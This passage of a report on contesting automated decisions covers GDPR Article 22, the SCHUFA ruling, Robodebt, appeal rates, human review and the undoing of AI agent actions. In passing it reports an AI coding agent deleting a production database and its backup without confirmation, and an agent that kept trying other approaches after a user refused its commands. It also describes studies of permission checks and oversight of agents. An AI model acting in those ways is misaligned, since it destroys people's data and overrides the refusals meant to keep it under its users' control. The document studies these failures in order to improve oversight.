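The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It prohibits them except in three circumstances, which the law firm TLT lists: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must provide suitable safeguards.

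It was unclear which company had to answer an objection when one produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because it was up to the bank to accept or reject her. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, and took the state to court when the authority declined to act.

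The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled for her on this point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) traces this to the German court's factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. The law firm Matheson explains that if only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an account of the scoring from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

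The ruling puts the duty to answer on the company that holds the reasons for the score. But SCHUFA does not make loans, so an applicant whose score is corrected still has to go back to the bank, and a complete remedy may take two organisations. Whether the ruling applies also depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. A bank that gives real weight to other evidence may fall outside it, so a bank whose employees merely click "confirm" has an incentive to claim that they consider other evidence.

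In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU said that one purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest the result. That November, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's inherited version of Article 22. Organisations may now let software alone make significant decisions on most of the legal grounds that data protection law recognises, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act keeps the right to contest but removes most of the prohibition on such decisions. The British approach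 therefore depends much more on how many people object, because a right to contest helps mainly those who use it, while a prohibition also protects those who never object.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt". People on benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, and the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual pay figures from the tax office, using a method called income averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual pay equally across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to prove that their report had been right. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

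Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in all, then lost the job. They claimed benefits for the second half and correctly reported no earnings. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The method works for people with steady full-time jobs, but many people who claim benefits do casual or seasonal work, or are students.

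Before Robodebt, the department compared the same two sets of records, but its officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do this work, as Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Some of the alleged debts dated back to 2010–11, so a person might have to find payslips from six years earlier. If they didn't answer, the department assumed a debt, added a 10% "recovery fee", and took the money from later benefits or tax refunds or sent in debt collectors. By Christmas 2016 it was issuing more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some recipients could not respond because of disadvantage,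 disability or distress.

People inside government objected from the start. In December 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee the following March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of her department about changes in how staff calculated debts because she feared the head was being misled. Taylor's warnings went unheeded, and she retired that July. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) quotes a tax official who asked the department in 2017 to "cease and desist" from using the tax office's data until it gave assurances about that use. The department carried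 on. A former principal legal officer later described a culture in which no one wanted to give the department's head bad news. Riotact reports that advice on the scheme's unlawfulness stayed with the lawyers for months.

Outside objectors did little better. After an outcry in the press, the department paused the scheme in January 2017 and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The inquiry could have stopped the scheme in its second year, but the Ombudsman's report in April concluded that the scheme complied with the law despite several flaws, and the department resumed it. The Ombudsman had depended on officials for evidence, and a senior member of the Ombudsman's staff told a later inquiry that she had never seen several documents warning that the scheme might be illegal (The New Daily, 2023). In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption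 Commission found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission. It cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either Wilson or Withnell.

Claimants could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could cancel a debt. Kyrou, the tribunal's president when he gave this account, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis of averaging, and another 114 or so that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging could not establish a debt in law. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department sent nobody, and its written submissions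 left two of his questions unanswered.

The department complied with such rulings one case at a time. The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the results. Decisions from its second tier were normally public, so by accepting its losses instead of appealing, the department kept the legal argument from the public. In May 2018 a recommendation against one appeal gave as its reason that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also didn't mention the adverse rulings to tribunal members in later cases. Its head was not told of them either, although the law required her to take relevant decisions into account. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

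Individual claimants had some form of notice, standing, an independent reviewer and a remedy, but they could not get the rule itself corrected. Tran's condition of authoritative corrigibility failed because no one who received the evidence had to act on it. That changed in September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme later that year, and the government ended it in June 2020.

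Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* quotes these figures from the 2021 judgment. The 431 tribunal decisions amount to about one for every thousand people affected.

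### How a group can challenge a rule

Murphy was ruling on a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. This lets a court settle a common question once, and it includes people who would never have appealed alone. The Robodebt action had about 648,000 members. This was more than the number of people with unlawful debts, because the action also covered people who had received a notice but whose debts were based on income details they supplied themselves. The government agreed to repay or cancel the invalid debts and paid a further A$112 million. Almost a third of the members received no payment (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*).

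A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later obtained internal documents that the lawyers who negotiated that settlement had not seen. In 2024 two members of the group applied to reopen the settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, and claims that need individual assessment will not be paid until mid-2028 or later. Someone who received a notice before Christmas 2016 could therefore wait almost twelve years for payment.

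Collective challenge is also expensive. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the applicants proposed to give A$71.25 million of the compensation to the company that had funded the case. The government was to pay up to A$60 million more for administration. People still had to come forward, and SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000.

Giving the tribunal more duties and powers is a cheaper way to generalise from one case. Kyrou describes the changes parliament made when it replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and can refer a case to a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes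 that under these rules the tribunal would have addressed averaging by March 2017. That seems plausible, since Carney's ruling would have been public, but a claimant would still have had to appeal. Kyrou also concedes that a department could avoid a panel ruling by offering to settle.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions across government without depending on claimants to object. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. In March 2026, Australian MP Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decision-making.

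### How many people appeal, and how many win

American health insurers publish some of the best figures on appeals. Many require "prior authorisation", which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient, and they increasingly use software to process these requests. The figures cover all denials and do not show which ones an algorithm made or influenced, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to automated refusals.

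KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment already received under plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures from the largest insurers, including those that run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes.

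| Type of plan and decision | Year | Denials appealed | Appeals that overturned the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Marketplace, bills for treatment | 2024 | under 1% | about 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | not reported | 47% |
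| Marketplace, prior authorisation, largest insurers | 2025 | not reported | 43% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows come from different sets of insurers and requests, so they do not show that success rates fell between 2024 and 2025. An overturned denial also does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal.

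In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials and won about 380,000 of the appeals (80.7%). Nobody knows how many of the roughly 3.6 million unchallenged denials were wrong. The success rate of appeals is a poor guide, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if even 11% of the unchallenged denials would have been overturned, more wrong denials were left in place than were corrected on appeal.

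Many people don't know that they can appeal beyond the insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Medicare Advantage patients don't need to know this, because their case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial on appeal. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no such automatic review. According to KFF, federal inspectors have suggested that automatic review makes insurers examine first appeals more carefully, which may help explain the higher success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage. The programmes also differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

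### Six appeals a month

The hypothetical benefits office flags 1,200 people a month as overpaid, and 120 of those flags are wrong. Suppose 5% of the wrongly flagged claimants appeal, nobody else does, and every appeal succeeds. The office then receives six appeals a month and corrects six errors, while the other 114 people lose money they were owed.

A manager who judges the model by its appeals will see six mistakes in 1,200 flags a month, an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%. Over a year, 72 people appeal, and the office wrongly takes money from 1,368 others who do not.

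If claimants who really were overpaid appeal at the same rate, the office gets another 54 appeals, which it rightly rejects, and the manager sees that 90% of appeals fail. A busy office might find this reassuring and conclude that most people who appeal have no real case. The 10% that succeed match the model's error rate only because both groups are equally likely to appeal, which the manager has no way of knowing. An office therefore can't work out how often its system is wrong from the number of appeals or the share that succeed.

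### Persistence, cost and gaming

Appeals favour persistent people who can read an official letter, find old payslips and wait on the telephone. The claimants most harmed by a missed payment may be the least able to do this. An office can reduce the disadvantage by accepting appeals by phone and through advice charities. The royal commission also asked the government to consider the public value of community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. The office can do more by using successful appeals to find similar errors. If a claimant wins because an employer reported wages twice, staff can search for every other case with duplicate wages and release the money before those people write in. Sacher and Santow would require agencies to tell people when an error has affected a decision about them.

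Cost is a fair objection to large-scale appeals. If all 1,200 flagged claimants appealed every month and each case took two hours, the office would need about sixteen full-time staff to hear them. Six appeals would take twelve hours. Most of the expense comes from unclear reasons and uncorrected rules, which lead new claimants to raise the same dispute. An organisation that saves money by ignoring appeals may pay more later, as the Australian government did.

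People can also game an appeal system. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that the welfare agency not recover a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. A claimant who knows this can appeal just to postpone payment. Collecting the money first would discourage this, but would hurt everyone with a good case. Deciding appeals within a couple of weeks leaves little to gain from delay and doesn't harm honest claimants. Organisations can game appeals too, by conceding each case before it sets a precedent, and the best-documented manoeuvring in Robodebt was by the department.

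None of these objections addresses errors that nobody appeals, and random sampling is the most direct way to find them. If the benefits office had someone check 100 randomly chosen flags each month, it should find about ten wrong ones. After three months and 300 checks, it could put the error rate at roughly 7% to 14%, which would rule out the manager's 0.5%. The sample might also show that most of the wrong flags have the same cause, which would help the office find the rule that needs changing.

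A reviewer has to compare the system's flag with the facts. An auditor who only confirmed that the Robodebt software had divided each annual income by 26 would have approved every calculation. Payslips would have shown what people earned each fortnight, but a lawyer would still have had to say whether averaging income was lawful.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that individual rights have a related limit on a larger scale, because remedies built on individual claims leave little room to contest what AI systems do to public debate or to the distribution of power. This is less of a limit in a benefits office, where the collective harm consists mostly of individual losses that an auditor or a class action can add up.

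However, sampling cannot replace appeals. An auditor may not know that an employer reported wages twice unless the claimant says so. The claimant also needs the money this week, and a sample of 100 of the 1,200 flags has an eleven-in-twelve chance of missing their case.

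## Human review: when a person in the process has real control

The benefits office could catch wrong flags without waiting for an appeal if a caseworker checked each one before the agent withheld any money. In human review, a person examines an automated result and has the power to change it. Organisations often point to this reviewer as proof that they control their software, and some laws require human review. But a caseworker who has thirty seconds for each flag, or who gets into trouble for rejecting one, has little real control.

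### Before, during and after an action

Reviewing an action before it happens can prevent harm, because the agent can't take the money until the caseworker agrees, but it also delays every correct deduction. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight of a live system as the most consequential kind. At that stage, a person can still step in before the result takes effect.

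A reviewer can watch a system during an action and stop it if something goes wrong, but only if the system is slow enough for a person to follow. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, along with its backup. The founder was watching from his computer, but the deletion took nine seconds and no step required his confirmation, as Aquino recounts in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026).

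Review after an action includes audits, samples and appeals. It leaves more time to investigate and can reveal patterns across cases. But by then the claimant has gone without the money, and the office may be unable to undo everything the agent did.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has real control only if they have enough information, time and competence to judge the case, the authority to overrule the system, and no penalty for doing so. The information has to include something the system didn't use. If the same wages were recorded twice, a caseworker who sees only the records behind the flag will accept it, while one who can ask for payslips may discover the duplicate. Competence includes knowing how the model tends to fail. Authority means the caseworker can release the money, rather than send a recommendation to someone who may ignore it.

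Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change a category. But according to TechDispatch, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

TechDispatch adds a condition from Sterz and colleagues (2024), "fitting intentions", which means that reviewers must want to prevent harm. An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, suggests that employers influence these intentions. Participants who got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias were no more likely to follow them than participants who got recommendations from a system that was not. They also tended to put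 their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer added to a process may therefore pursue the same target as everyone else.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

TechDispatch lists twelve assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of human oversight, with a case against each.

| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died |
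| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British health service, missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI suggested the wrong score |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score, although the decision was theirs |
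| Reviewers have the authority to decide | When an algorithm adjusted school exam grades in England in 2020, the regulator's external advisory group could not change how it was applied |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots had too little training to override software that pushed the nose down, which contributed to two fatal crashes |
| Reviewers have the means to override the system | Polish employment advisers lacked the time and guidance to correct jobseekers' categories |
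| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Reviewers can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
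| Reviewers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on her phone when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

These cases are all failures, so they can't show how often the assumptions hold. Some also had several causes, and the exam case concerns an advisory group rather than people reviewing individual grades. But the cases do show that many of the problems with the system's design, the workload or the training existed before the reviewer started work. Blaming the reviewer doesn't fix those problems. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation.

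In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work. Checking is hardest when the reviewer can only repeat what the machine did. It is easier in a benefits office, where a caseworker can compare the model's estimate with a payslip.

### Article 14 and three kinds of overseer

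The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the Act would cover the invented office if it were in the EU. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supplier either builds in the necessary measures or specifies measures for the deployer to take, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

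- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

The rule is stricter for systems that remotely identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

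Together these articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the time spent on each case or the share of errors reviewers must catch. Knowing about automation bias doesn't make reviewers immune to it, so an office could have trained staff and a working stop button and still approve nearly everything.

Human oversight can also mean different roles in law. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* distinguishes three: making the final decision, operating the system, or serving as one input in a supply chain. A caseworker who must approve each deduction is a final decision-maker, whose involvement can take a decision outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Someone who monitors the agent and can halt it is a system operator, which is closer to the role Article 14 describes. The supply-chain category seems to fit people whose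 checking is bought in as one component of a service, such as contractors who get a few seconds to judge each social media post that software has flagged.

Each role gives a person a different kind of control. The operator may be able to stop the whole agent but not release one claimant's money, while the caseworker can release the money but not stop the agent. Goldenfein argues that organisations use these arrangements to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. An organisation that says it has "a human in the loop" could mean any of these people, so it helps to ask which one.

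### Accepting wrong advice

Experiments can measure automation bias because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. In the mammography study (*Radiology*, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with scores suggested by an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The antidepressant study (Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 clinicians on written patient cases. Simple explanations made wrong recommendations more harmful, perhaps by making the advice look better supported than it was.

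In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

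People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and it is still large.

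In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate both with and without the chatbot. In the third, the researchers offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Caseworkers rarely find out which of the flags they approved were wrong.

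Goldenfein objects that researchers draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, used a task closer to office work. They gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were the same whether the managers were told that they came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

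Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It did affect managers whose own companies list AI agents on their organisation charts, as 23% of managers in the initial survey reported. These managers checked work less well under the "AI employee" label than under the "AI tool" label, and their combined score for errors caught and false alarms fell from 44 to about 37, or 16%. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Their requests for an additional review by someone else rose from 50% to about 72%.

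If the survey's 23% also held among the 813, the group had fewer than 200 people, split across three labels, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect. A published summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports an 18% fall in errors found but does not mention that the effect appeared only in this group.

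### What approval rates reveal

People seldom overrule the automated systems they use at work. According to TechDispatch, an external audit found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

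A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. At the benefits office, 90% of the flags are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 90% of them. If the caseworkers approved 97%, they would reject only 36 of the 1,200 flags and miss at least 84 of the 120 wrong ones. An approval rate is therefore informative only alongside an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

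Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

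The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The experiment also doesn't show how many safe commands the check would have blocked. The fall in vigilance over a session is still hard to dismiss, because the people compared were doing the same task under the same conditions.

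How a tool asks for approval matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command to run a script can look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

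People are more critical when an agent asks them to approve something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also give a person something to judge. When a user refuses a single command, the agent may not recognise that they object to the whole idea. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals.

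### The arithmetic of volume

The number of reviewers an organisation needs follows from a simple formula:

**reviewers needed = cases × share reviewed × minutes per case ÷ minutes available per reviewer**

If the benefits office reviews all 1,200 flags a month and spends 20 minutes on each, it needs 400 hours of work, or about 2.7 people at 150 hours each. With ten times as many flags, it would need about 27 people. If it kept the original 2.7, they could spend two minutes on each flag, or 20 minutes on one flag in ten and leave the rest unchecked.

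The formula counts hours of review rather than mistakes corrected. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, unpaid participants rejected wrong advice 20% of the time. If the caseworkers rejected wrong flags at the same rate, they would correct 24 of the 120, which works out to almost 17 hours of review per correction. At a rate of 42%, they would correct about 50. Real caseworkers could do better or worse, but an office that doesn't measure its own rate can't know how many mistakes those 400 hours correct.

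In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company asked engineers to double their output with AI, measured by the number of code changes they merged into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

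The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

With 3.1 times as many changes, these percentages imply about 2.4 times as many human reviews as before, but only about 1.7 times as many changes with written comments. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Commented reviews grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout.

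Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and against the idea that less human review must immediately produce more errors. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little. But He and colleagues caution that reverts are a coarse measure, which misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Such a figure would be even less reassuring for a benefits office, because a wrong decision leaves no comparable record if the claimant never appeals.

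### Does a reviewer excuse a flawed system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies still make algorithms seem safe enough to adopt, and so legitimise flawed systems without fixing them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before a public body approves the system. TechDispatch makes a similar case and adds that governments should ban systems that violate fundamental rights rather than assign people to supervise them.

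The evidence on automation bias supports Green's main premise. His argument is strongest when the rule itself is at fault, because a caseworker who corrects one flag leaves the rule in place for the next claimant. But this does not justify removing reviewers. A flawed model does more harm if nobody checks it, and the experiments with payment and feedback suggest that better conditions can make review more effective. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation that cites its reviewers as a reason to trust the system.

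Reviewing a random sample of cases instead of every case gives staff more time for each one and shows how often the system is wrong. TechDispatch warns that sampling usually reveals harm only after it has happened. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, but cites no trial of this method.

An office can also test its reviewers with planted errors. Airport security software does this by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. If the benefits office mixed 20 flags it knew to be wrong into each month's work, without letting the agent act on them, it could measure how many its caseworkers caught and give them the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave's participants had.

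Review by risk sends the most doubtful or harmful cases to people and lets the rest through. Suppose 300 of the office's flags involve conflicting employer records, and these contain 90 of the 120 wrong flags. Reviewing them for 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, compared with 400 for all the flags. The other 900 flags would still contain 30 mistakes, so the office would also need to review a sample of them. The method also fails if the model is confidently wrong, because the cases that most need a person will look safe.

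*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that screening by risk was the only approval method claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and that no product used it. In August, Anthropic made a related method the default for many Claude Code users, with software that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those using the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This supports the method, but users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

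Screening also moves control to whoever decides what counts as risky. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative commercial agents offer to constant permission requests is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. An office that adopts one needs to set the reviewer's rules, or at least be able to change them. Otherwise, the supplier will decide which cases the office's staff see.

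Software can instead help people review. The best figures come from scientific peer review, though the comparison is loose. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 AI conference, where 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 49.4% thought the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

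In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But the overlap between AI reviewers' criticisms was 20.9%, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer may add much less than a second human reviewer.

The most useful tool for the benefits office would probably be one that finds evidence, for example by placing two suspiciously similar wage reports side by side. If the software also gives a verdict, the office can withhold it until the caseworker has recorded a judgement, as some radiology departments do with AI readings. The caseworker can then compare the software's verdict with their own.

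## Undoing an action: what can be restored, offset or neither

Even careful caseworkers will approve some wrong flags, and the agent will then withhold money from people who owe nothing. An appeal or an audit may later reveal the mistake, but that helps the claimant only if the office can undo what the agent did.

### Stopping, reversing, compensating and repairing

Stopping a system prevents further actions but leaves the earlier ones in place. If the head of benefits switches the agent off, nobody else loses money, but the claimants who lost it last month are still without it. A sudden stop can also leave a job half finished. If the agent stops after withholding the money but before sending the letter, the claimant gets a smaller payment and no explanation.

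The office can reverse the deduction while it exists only in the office's own records. A clerk who spots it before payday can cancel it, and the claimant receives the usual amount. After payday, the office can only compensate the claimant by paying the missing money late. This corrects the office's accounts, but the claimant has lived for days or weeks without the money.

Repairing harm means dealing with consequences that a late payment doesn't offset, such as a bank charge, a landlord's warning or weeks of worry. The office may need others' help, since it can't order a landlord to withdraw a warning. Repair can also take much longer than repayment. In Australia, a court was still approving further compensation for Robodebt about five years after the first settlement.

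### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring exactly what existed before an AI agent acted:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority and access to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

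A log of every deduction would meet only the requirement for a record. It wouldn't give a caseworker the power to release the money, and it wouldn't help once a landlord had charged a late fee.

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples in the table apply the classes to the benefits office.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
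|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Act alone | Reading a wage record |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify someone | Editing a draft letter that has saved versions |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Withholding a small sum that the office can quickly repay |
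| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Closing a claim that only a senior official can reopen |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone | Sending a claimant's file to a stranger |

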